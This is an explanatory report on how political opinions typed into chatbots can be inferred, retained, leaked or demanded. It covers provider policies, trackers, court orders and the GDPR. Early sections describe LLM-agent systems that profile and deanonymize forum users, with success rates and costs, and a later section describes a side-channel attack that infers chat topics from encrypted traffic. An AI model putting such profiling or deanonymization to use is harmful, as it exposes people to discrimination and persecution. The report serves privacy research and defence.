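Inference becomes more dangerous when someone can automate it and link the result to a real person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. One fetches a user's posts, one extracts personal details, one resolves contradictions and one directs the others. Given 250 Reddit accounts, the system produced an average of 86 attributes per user, more than 120 times faster than human profilers. It could use even minor remarks, such as a complaint about the cramped seats in a small sports car, which hinted at the writer's height.

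In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to stay anonymous.

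A smaller experiment used data closer to chatbot logs. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work, then published the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of them and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. It named two others who did not quite fit, and it refused or gave up on the remaining 22. Research projects are unusually distinctive, so a chat about a landlord would be harder to trace. But Jana's message about her brother would be easier to trace if she had also mentioned her choir, her town and her job in the same chat history.

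A chat log that shows its author's party membership exposes her politics only if someone can link the log to her, and each trait a model infers from it narrows down who she could be.

### Rare views and wrong labels

Lee and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Someone searching real chat logs for a particular opinion would usually be looking for a minority of users, so the same classifier would wrongly flag many more people for each one it correctly identified.

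Suppose that 10% of users hold a certain view and that a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the view whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the view whom it leaves alone. Among 1,000 users, 100 hold the view, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. Only 80 of the 260 flags are correct, or about 31%:

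(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

| Share of users who hold the view | Correct flags per 1,000 users | Wrong flags per 1,000 users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The last row might describe a search for members of a small banned party like the one Jana's brother joined. Wrongly flagging fewer people helps most. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 2% of people without the view, about 82% of its flags would be correct at a 10% share. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about finding names. If few of the people in a search have a true match, any match the system reports is probably false, so they designed their system to abstain when unsure.

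How much the errors matter depends on who uses the list. A list that is 31% correct would be useful to a campaign trying to reach supporters of a small party, because only 10% of the population supports that party. Each mistake would waste an advertisement. If a security service or an employer used the same list, 180 people could face suspicion for an opinion they do not hold.

A wrong political label can harm someone about as much as a correct one, because an official who discriminates acts on what he believes about her. She cannot correct a label she has never seen, and even if she learns of it, she may struggle to prove that she does not secretly support a party. A wrong label can also affect her less visibly, by changing the answers she gets from a chatbot. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adapts its answers to the politics it infers.

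The model also made more mistakes about some groups than others. Zaman and Garimella read a sample of its explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes, for instance treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It correctly identified 46% of the women after reading a quarter of their messages, and only 50% after reading all of them. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, usually the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone over 45.

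A model could also rely on political stereotypes. If Jana often chats about cargo bikes, lentils and her uninsulated flat, a model might well guess, correctly, that she votes Green. Her neighbour might chat about the same things but vote for the Christian Democrats. The model would probably guess that he votes Green too, and another year of similar chats would only make it more confident in that wrong guess.

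### Rewriting text to block inference

The usual first defence is to remove names, places and other identifying details. Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool and then repeated their test. GPT-4 still identified location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool worked fairly well where people had stated a fact outright, and poorly where the model had to deduce it from slang or context.

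People are also poor at judging what a model can infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which traits a model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. When asked to rewrite the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which worked worst because the revealing detail usually survived in different words. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better.

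ChatGPT blocked more inferences than the participants did. But anyone who asks ChatGPT to disguise a message has already sent the original to OpenAI, so this protects them only from other readers. To hide the original from the provider, users have to rewrite it on their own device, usually with a smaller model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes the standard method, in which one model guesses the writer's traits from the text and another rewrites it until the guesses fail. With small local models, this tends to ruin the text. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this by training one small model to rewrite the text, guess the writer's traits and judge whether the meaning has survived.

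Changing less text would also help. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiling system that links its guesses to the posts behind them. On invented profiles, the system had 86.7% success at inferring the kinds of traits that Staab and colleagues studied, and it cited evidence for more than 98% of its predictions. A tool on the user's side could use the same links to rewrite only the few revealing posts. That would suit protection against political inference, because Lee and colleagues found that one or two texts per person provided most of the signal.

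Other tools hide who wrote a text instead of what the text reveals. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a system that rewrites text in a different style. It lowered an author-identification program's F1 score from 66 to 26 out of 100. A stricter method that adds random noise to the writing process lowered the score to 7 but left the text close to gibberish. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), rewriting guided by an analysis of the author's style reduced identification to almost random guessing when the program chose from a fixed list of candidates. Simple paraphrasing again protected less.

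These tools mostly target age, location, occupation and writing style, so it is uncertain how well they would hide a party preference. Another difficulty is that the answer a user needs may depend on the revealing part of the message. If a tool deleted "I vote Green" from Jana's question about coalitions, the chatbot could no longer tell her which one would suit her. She could instead ask which coalitions would suit a Green voter and which would suit a Christian Democrat, without saying which she is.

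## What do providers keep, train on and remember today?

The big chatbot companies train their models on consumers' conversations unless the user switches this off. ChatGPT and Claude also keep a chat until the user deletes it, and copies of some chats last for years after deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not treat political opinions separately in their storage and memory rules, so they normally keep a message like "I vote Green" for as long as any other.

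### Training by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six trained on consumer chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. In February 2026, Christakis found the same default at ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. The Chinese service DeepSeek also reserves the right to train on chats, but its public documents do not make clear whether it does so by default. Christakis left out Meta AI because it runs inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, whose own use of data matters as much as the chatbot's policy.

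King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customers opt in, the opposite of the default for personal accounts. A party leaflet drafted on a free personal account is therefore more likely to be used for training than the same leaflet drafted on a company account.

Anthropic was the last of the six to change its default. Until autumn 2025 it used consumer chats for training only if users sent feedback or otherwise agreed. It then showed existing users new terms and a switch for training. To keep using Claude, they had to decide by 8 October 2025. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded it for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because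 Anthropic did ask, but according to Christakis the switch was already on, and anyone who accepted the terms without changing it had agreed to training.

The table's entries for ChatGPT and Claude mostly follow the companies' own pages from July to October 2026. Those for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek follow Christakis's comparison of February 2026, and their providers may have changed the rules since. "None listed" means the comparison gives no figure.

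| Service | How to stop training | Storage of ordinary chats | Temporary chats | Storage of flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One setting; chat history stays | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; no training | No separate period for reviewed chats; longer if OpenAI bans the content or account |
| Claude | One setting; chat history stays | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified training copies up to 5 years | Not in history; no training | Flagged text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
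| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity", which also stops chats from being saved | Up to 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off | No training | Reviewed chats up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Grok | Separate settings on X and grok.com | About 30 days after the user deletes them | About 30 days; no training | No separate period |
| DeepSeek | A right to opt out, but no clear path to it | None listed | None listed | No separate period |

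### What an opt-out leaves open

Users lose more by opting out of training on some services than on others. ChatGPT users can switch off training and keep their chat history, which Christakis considers a benchmark for meaningful choice. Google's "Keep Activity" setting controls both. If Jana wants to return to her chat about coalitions next week, she has to leave the setting on, and Google may then use the chat to improve its models.

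Grok users who want to opt out of training may have to change two settings, because the version on the social network X and the separate website have their own controls. Since January 2026, X has also claimed in its terms a broad licence to users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, including for training. According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out.

The wording of the controls can also influence users' choices. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that this label makes users feel guilty for refusing and doesn't describe what happens to their chats.

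If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI and xAI may still train on the whole conversation. Christakis counted "at least two" providers with such a rule, and Anthropic has one too. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared Anthropic's privacy policies of January and July 2026. It found that under both, the company uses chats that people report through its feedback buttons, even if they have opted out. Google's promise not to train on the chats of users who turn off "Keep Activity" covers only those who send no feedback, which suggests a similar exception.

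Perceived bias gives people a particular reason to rate answers in political chats. If Jana thinks a reply about the Greens is biased, she may well click thumbs down. The provider then receives her complaint along with everything else she wrote in that chat, including how she votes. Anthropic keeps feedback and the related data for five years.

Anthropic makes another exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review, which it uses to improve its detection of harmful content whatever the user has chosen. It removes the link to the user's account before training its safety models on them, but reserves the right to restore that link to enforce its rules. The July 2026 policy also widened the description of what its systems might flag, adding "harmful content" to possible violations of the usage policy. Anthropic could therefore train on Jana's message about her brother if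 its systems flagged it, even though she had opted out.

### Thirty days or five years

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told users that it would keep their data for five years if they allowed training and for 30 days if they did not. According to a later help page, *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, so someone who has switched off training but never deletes anything still has all her old chats in her history. The five years apply to de-identified copies in the systems that prepare training data.

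Christakis criticises Anthropic for using one setting to control both whether chats are used for training and how long they are stored. A user who is willing to help improve Claude may not realise she is also agreeing to much longer storage.

Deleting a chat seems to remove more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic does not use a deleted chat to train future models, although the chat stays in any training run that has already begun, and Christakis reports that deletion also ends the five-year period early. OpenAI promises in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) to remove deleted chats within 30 days, except for content it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. It does not say when it will delete those copies. If Jana allows training and deletes "I vote Green" six months later, OpenAI could still have the sentence, without her name, years afterwards.

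The message about her brother shows how far the periods diverge. Suppose Jana sends it on 1 December 2026 and deletes it the next day:

- On ChatGPT, OpenAI should remove it by 1 January 2027, unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep it or has already made a training copy.
- On Claude, the same date applies if nothing flags the message. If a safety filter flags it as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033.
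- On Gemini, a copy that a reviewer has seen could last until December 2029.

Jana could not tell which of these dates applies to her, because providers do not normally tell users that a chat has been flagged or reviewed. The longest retention periods also apply to the chats most likely to attract attention, such as those about banned parties and the police.

Temporary chats avoid many of these copies, but a temporary ChatGPT chat can still draw on what the chatbot already remembers about the user unless she selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, subject to her usual training and memory settings.

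Christakis reports that OpenAI keeps audio and video clips from voice conversations for as long as the chat remains in the user's history. Google does not use recordings from Gemini Live, its voice mode, to improve its services by default, but it treats the transcripts like other chats. A recording captures Jana's tone as well as her words, so it matters whether a provider keeps the recording or only the transcript.

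### What ChatGPT remembers

According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI told the news site in February 2024 that it steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to. OpenAI repeated this, with the same example and exception, on a later help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

The main help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns more plainly that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The two statements are compatible because the first describes what OpenAI trains the model to do, and the second covers cases where the model doesn't do it.

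It is unclear whether either statement covers political opinions. The memory page does not mention them or define "sensitive". If OpenAI means the GDPR's special categories, which include political opinions, ChatGPT should not save "votes Green" unless Jana asks it to. If OpenAI means only things like medical records and passwords, ChatGPT could save her vote without being asked.

ChatGPT's memory has also become harder to check. The older version keeps a list of separate notes, such as "User prefers concise answers", which the user can read and delete one by one. The newer version continually updates a broader summary and can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Jana could therefore read the summary, find nothing about politics and still get answers that rely on her old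 chats about the Greens. Replies sometimes come with a list of sources, but it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

Removing something from ChatGPT's memory takes several steps. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT brings a subject up, but leaves the original chat in place. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a note that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove the record of her vote completely, Jana would have to delete the note, the chat and any file or email that mentions it, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. OpenAI can also use remembered information for training if she has left the training setting on.

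An outside study, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined the notes saved by the older kind of memory in more than 1,200 ChatGPT archives that users had donated for research. Of these users, 766 had at least one note, and together they had 12,112 notes, or about 16 each. The study used GPT-5 to label the kinds of personal information in the notes.

About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 23 contained medical records, some with the names and doses of psychiatric drugs, information of a kind that OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save unprompted. Only 0.6% of all notes showed any sign that the user had asked for them. The true share may be higher, because a note such as "User's wife is pregnant" does not show whether the user asked ChatGPT to save it. Users may also have requested a few of the medical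 notes.

Garimella used GPT-5 to look for special categories of data, including political views, but reports no separate count for political views. The audit shows that notes on sensitive subjects are saved, but not how often they concern politics. Garimella calls the work a first pass that still needs manual checking.

The study is more informative about people like Jana's brother. It found 703 notes with identifying information about someone other than the user, such as a child, a partner or a colleague, and more than a quarter of the users with notes had at least one. So ChatGPT could plausibly save "User's brother joined a banned party", and he would have no way of knowing that the note existed.

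Garimella also had GPT-5 rate the risk that someone could identify a user from their combined notes alone. Among the 577 users with at least three notes, it rated 83% as medium risk and 2.3% as high risk. A high-risk profile might include a name, an employer, a job and a city. If the notes also contain "votes Green", anyone who obtains them learns a named person's politics.

### What the companies promise about politics

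In the documents described here, OpenAI and Anthropic do not directly say whether memory may store a user's political opinions, whether the company may infer them, or whether it removes them before training.

OpenAI comes closest to ruling out inferences from sensitive data. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company does not process such data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy* dates the addition of this sentence to 2 May 2026. The sentence appears among the disclosures for residents of certain American states, and the European policy has no equivalent.

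The promise rules out using sensitive data to infer something else, such as Jana's income from her vote, but it does not clearly rule out using ordinary data to infer something sensitive, such as her vote from her chats about cargo bikes and insulation. Lee and colleagues tested this second kind of inference on Reddit. The phrase "for the purpose of" leaves another gap, because a model might adapt to a user's politics without anyone intending to infer them. OpenAI also does not define "sensitive data" in the policy.

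OpenAI mentions neither political opinions nor special category data in its European privacy policy. It lists sensitivity only as one of several factors in deciding how long to keep information. It gives legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on users' chats, but asks for consent before personalising advertisements.

Filters are the other possible safeguard. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", but did not say which data it considers sensitive or how much the tools catch. Christakis reports that Google and Anthropic also use filters designed to remove identifying details from chats before people review them. Such a filter would remove Jana's name and address, but it isn't designed to remove "I vote Green", which identifies nobody on its own.

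Health data gets more specific treatment. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log of changes, lists a separate health data policy from January 2026 for users in American states with consumer health data laws who connect health apps to Claude. It lists no such policy for political data. One likely reason is that a connected health app is a recognisable source, so a company can attach rules and a consent screen to it, while political opinions come up in the middle of chats about rent, family and holidays.

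### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about storage and training comes from the companies' own descriptions. King and colleagues and Christakis compared these descriptions. Open Terms Archive and ConductAtlas can show that a company changed its wording, which makes it harder to alter a promise unnoticed, but they cannot show whether the company's systems work as promised. None of the four tested whether deleted chats leave the servers after 30 days, or whether turning off the training setting keeps chats out of the training data.

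Garimella's audit went further because it used records from real accounts, taken from the archives that ChatGPT lets users download. These archives include saved notes but not safety flags, reviewers' copies or training sets, so users can't see those records by downloading their own archives.

In its own published test, Google measured how often its Gemini 2 models repeated passages from their training data. According to Christakis, it found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised. This is reassuring about one kind of leak, although the result depends on what the test could detect.

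Asking the chatbot is not a reliable check either. In February 2026 Christakis asked all five services how likely it was that unpublished ideas from a consumer chat would reach other users. Each first described the risk as very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training, deleting chats or leaving out distinctive details. DeepSeek advised users to assume that others could read anything they typed. Christakis does not treat the answers as evidence of what the companies do, because language models can be wrong about their own provider's practices.

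## Who besides the provider can learn what a user said?

Advertising and analytics companies often receive the titles of people's chats, and sometimes the exact words. Search engines have listed chats that users shared by link, courts and police have obtained chat logs, and security failures have exposed other chats. Someone watching encrypted traffic can sometimes guess a chat's topic. There is good evidence for all of these routes, but very little evidence that anyone has used them to harm a person for a political opinion typed into a chatbot.

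### Trackers on the chat page

Website owners often add scripts from other companies to count visits or measure advertising. These trackers read the page's address and title. Chatbots give each conversation its own page, and the software writes the title from what the user asked. If a user's question about coalitions gets the title "Coalitions for Green voters", a tracker on the page can copy it.

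Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbot websites share users' conversations with trackers in *Penny for Your Prompts*. In May 2026 they opened free accounts on 42 chatbot websites from the United States, accepted all cookies and submitted prepared prompts. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts and the titles the chatbots generated. Of the 42 sites, 21 sent titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and lost sleep, and legal chatbots passed on text about the user's immigration status.

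Tracking companies often learn who the user is as well. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address, and in eight of those the same company received both the address and the titles or prompts. Many sites send the address as a hash, a code calculated from it, but this gives little protection because an advertising company that already knows the address can calculate the same code and match it to the user's profile.

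ChatGPT and Grok were among the 13, but both had removed the trackers by the time Bekos and colleagues checked again. The researchers notified the other companies. TheLawGPT fixed the problem, and six others acknowledged the message or forwarded it internally. Several of the leaking sites had privacy notices saying they did not sell data or share it for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues think companies may not realise how much the trackers they install collect.

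A second team, working in Spain, where European privacy law applies, examined the websites of nine major chatbot services and the Android apps of eight (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*). The team varied the cookie choice, the type of account and whether the user shared the chat (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six websites and three apps passed on material from the conversations, such as links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

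Links to chats were the most common leak, and five websites leaked them. According to LeakyLM, the team's first report from May 2026, ChatGPT and Claude links opened only for the account holder unless she shared the chat, while Grok links opened for anyone by default. A company that received a Grok link could therefore read the whole chat, though the team found no evidence that any company did.

Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, lists Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as the websites that passed on titles. Bekos and colleagues recorded no leak from Gemini, probably because they left out flows to a provider's own domains, whereas the Spanish team counted Google's advertising services as third parties even for Google's own chatbot. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier American test, also found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and that three sent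 readable conversation text, including parts of the replies.

Rejecting cookies helps on some services. On Claude, it stopped the company from forwarding user events to eleven advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. But Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers on four of the nine services kept collecting data after the user had refused, and that paying for a subscription made no clear difference. Ad blockers cannot stop all of this tracking either, because Claude and Grok send some data to the advertising companies from their own servers rather than through the user's browser.

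Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. The Spanish team told xAI about Grok's public links on 17 April. Cornelißen reports that xAI had not replied by September and that the links were still public. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August, although the researchers do not know whether their work prompted it. Spain's data protection authority asked for a discussion among the EU's data protection authorities, but no result has been published so far.

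These researchers tested questions about the weather, dentists, health and legal problems, but none about politics. Trackers copy a title whatever it is about, so they would presumably also copy one about a coalition or a banned party.

### Shared links and search engines

Most chatbots let users share a chat through a link. On all nine services in the Spanish study, anyone with such a link could read the chat without logging in. Nine outside companies also had trackers on the pages that displayed shared chats.

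Many users learned how public shared chats could be in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT's sharing window had a checkbox that made a chat "discoverable", and in late July journalists found thousands of such chats through Google. Some contained details of people's health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take down the results. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, whose users had only pressed a share button. Some users of Meta's AI app had also posted their chats to a public feed, apparently without realising it (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*).

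It happened again with Claude in July 2026, when Reddit users showed how to find shared chats through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* put the number at 200 or more. Anthropic said that it had not given search engines a list of the chats, and that links become discoverable when users post them publicly. The search results later disappeared.

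Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found a technical reason why shared Claude chats appeared in Google's index. Anthropic had put an instruction on the shared pages for search engines not to list them, but a separate file blocked Google from visiting the pages, so Google never read the instruction. Google could still list a page's address if it found a link to it elsewhere on the web.

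Some shared chats contain political opinions. At the rates Zu found in ShareChat, a collection of chats made public by link, roughly 24,000 of its conversations were political, and nearly 7,000 of those contained the user's own opinion. Researchers compiled the collection without hacking anyone, and a political party or an intelligence service could collect such links too.

People may also forget what a long chat contains. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed shared conversations and found that in longer ones, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. If Jana shared a link to show a friend the chatbot's summary of a party programme, the link would also reveal anything she said later in the chat about her brother.

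### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text of a user's message from their internet provider and from others on the same network, but not the size and timing of the data. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and the size and timing of those pieces vary somewhat with the topic.

McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, tested whether an observer could identify the topic of a question from the encrypted reply alone. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), they sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the money-laundering questions. For 17 of the models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of its flags are correct with how many of the target questions it finds. Scores were lower for models from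 Google and Amazon, between 71% and 84%.

An observer has to choose a topic in advance and train the software on examples of it. The method could perhaps detect that someone was asking about a particular banned party, but it could not recover Jana's message or tell whether she supported the party.

The accuracy of this method on a whole country's traffic is also uncertain. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target chats without any false alarms, even if only one chat in 10,000 was on the topic. They warn that this is an extrapolation. The experiment included fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a small error rate. If the software found 20% of the target chats but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 others, then in 10,000 chats it would raise about ten false alarms and have a one in five chance of finding the single target,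 so about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The researchers warned the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random filler to each piece of a reply to hide its length. In a test on one model, the filler lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but McDonald and Bar Or think it probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. They warn that the attack could reveal conversations about political dissent, although they tested it only on money laundering and describe no real attack.

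### Lawsuits

A court can override a provider's rules for deleting chats. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered chats that users had already deleted, which OpenAI usually erases within 30 days, including those of people who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept the data it had already set aside.

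The publishers also wanted to read a sample of conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million after removing identifying details, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. If the sample resembled Zu's collections, about 780,000 of those conversations would touch on politics and about 90,000 would contain the user's own political opinion. The sample is not made public, and court rules limit who may see it and why, but the publishers' lawyers and experts are strangers to the users.

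Other litigants can ask for a particular person's chats, for example in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. OpenAI says in guidance from April 2026 that it produces such data only as the law permits and notifies the user first where it legally can.

### Police and government requests

Government requests are still rare compared with the number of users, but they are rising quickly. The table combines two half-yearly OpenAI reports with newer totals from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and one report from Anthropic. The numbers in brackets show how often the company handed over data, if it published that figure.

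| Company and period | Requests for account details only | Requests for chat content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI received eleven times as many requests for chat content in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024. The increase presumably comes partly from growth in the number of users and partly from police learning that chat logs exist. When agencies asked for content in late 2025, OpenAI provided data in 62 of 75 cases, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve the data of 29 accounts. Such requests keep a user's records from being deleted while an agency seeks permission to see them.

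The counts do not show what the agencies were investigating, and they leave out chats that police obtain without asking the provider, for instance from an unlocked phone. Chats have already served as evidence in ordinary criminal cases. In October 2025, US prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

Anthropic requires valid legal process for these requests, such as a subpoena or a warrant, and may reject any that are too broad or vague. OpenAI also requires valid legal process, which must be consistent with international human rights norms. Both companies make exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety.

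### Breaches and resold chats

Technical mistakes can also expose chats. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see titles from other people's chat histories and, in some cases, the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat history. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else had already copied the data.

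Some chats end up for sale. SC Media reports that a researcher named Dryburgh ran 205 searches on a commercial platform that helps companies appear in chatbots' answers. He retrieved about 490 prompts on sensitive subjects from at least 435 people, some of whom disclosed their immigration status. The platform had replaced users' names with codes but kept the conversations in full, so any names people had typed remained. One way outsiders can collect such text is through browser extensions. Bekos and colleagues mention a report on malicious extensions that copied conversations from ten AI services. The provider can do little about this, because the extension reads the page on the user's computer.

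### The same chat in another country

The harm a leaked chat can do depends heavily on where the user lives. If Jana's message about her vote reached an advertiser, she might see more adverts for heat pumps. If she lived in a country that jails members of the opposition and the message reached the authorities, they could investigate her.

Governments have prosecuted people over private messages. In 2016 the Thai authorities charged an activist's mother with insulting the monarchy after she replied with a single word, roughly "I see", to someone else's private Facebook message. A court acquitted her in 2020. A chatbot log would usually give a prosecutor much more text, in the suspect's own words and with the time of each message.

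An American company can refuse a foreign request that does not meet its rules, although it may then risk losing access to that country's market. A provider based in the requesting country has much less freedom to refuse. OpenAI's human rights condition would probably protect someone who had criticised a dictator. It is harder to say whether it would protect Jana's brother, because the European Court of Human Rights has accepted some party bans and rejected others.

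The law can also change after someone has typed a message. If Jana wrote about her brother's political party while it was legal and the party was later banned, the stored chat could help the police find him.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government prosecuting someone for a political opinion typed into a chatbot. *Whisper Leak*, the tracker studies and the companies' transparency reports do not contain one. That is weak reassurance, because transparency reports give only totals and the governments most likely to bring such cases are often the least open about their evidence.

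## When does a conversation count as political-opinion data under the GDPR?

A conversation counts when it reveals the political opinions of someone the provider could identify, whether that is the user or a person the user mentions. "I vote Green" clearly qualifies. Six months of chats about vegetarian cooking and cycling may also qualify, because European judges have held that data can reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. But the leading rulings concerned a public register, a pharmacy, a social network and a website for adverts, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to chat logs. If a conversation does count, the provider needs a special justification for everything it does with that data, including saving it.

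### A ban with ten exceptions

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans the processing of personal data "revealing" political opinions. Processing includes practically anything a company can do with data, such as collecting, storing, reading or deleting it. A provider therefore processes Jana's message about her vote when its servers receive it, when the model replies and when the chat goes into her history.

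Article 9(2) contains ten exceptions (reprinted in Korff (2024), *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*). Most have little to do with chatbots. They concern employment and social security law, medical care, public health, research and archives, and emergencies in which someone is unable to consent. An exception for "substantial public interest" applies only if an EU or national law provides for it. Political parties may process data about their members, former members and regular contacts, so a party could perhaps run a chatbot for its members on that basis, provided it did not pass the data to outsiders without the members' consent. Another exception covers legal claims.

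Barczentewicz notes in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that two exceptions are likely to matter to a business. One is explicit consent, a clear and specific agreement to a stated use. The other covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

A provider also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. The six possible bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or someone else. For Jana's lentil recipes, the provider can rely on its contract with her, because it cannot answer her questions without processing them. The contract would also satisfy Article 6 for "I vote Green", but Article 9 has no exception for contracts. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*, therefore concludes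 that online shops selling medicines usually need explicit consent, unless the exception for health care applies. A chatbot provider answering a political question cannot use that exception.

Legitimate interests are not enough on their own either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, holds that a company must meet an Article 9 exception as well as having a legal basis under Article 6. Korff is stricter, arguing that legitimate interests can support the use of sensitive data in only three situations: an organisation such as a party handling its own members' data, data that people have made public themselves, and legal claims. The difference matters most for training, because OpenAI, for example, relies on legitimate interests to train on chats.

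### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

The word "revealing" largely determines how far the ban reaches. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, examined it in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), better known as OT. Lithuanian law required heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often work out someone's sexual orientation from a spouse's name. The CJEU held that publishing such details counts as processing special category data, because readers can learn the sensitive fact by "comparison or deduction".

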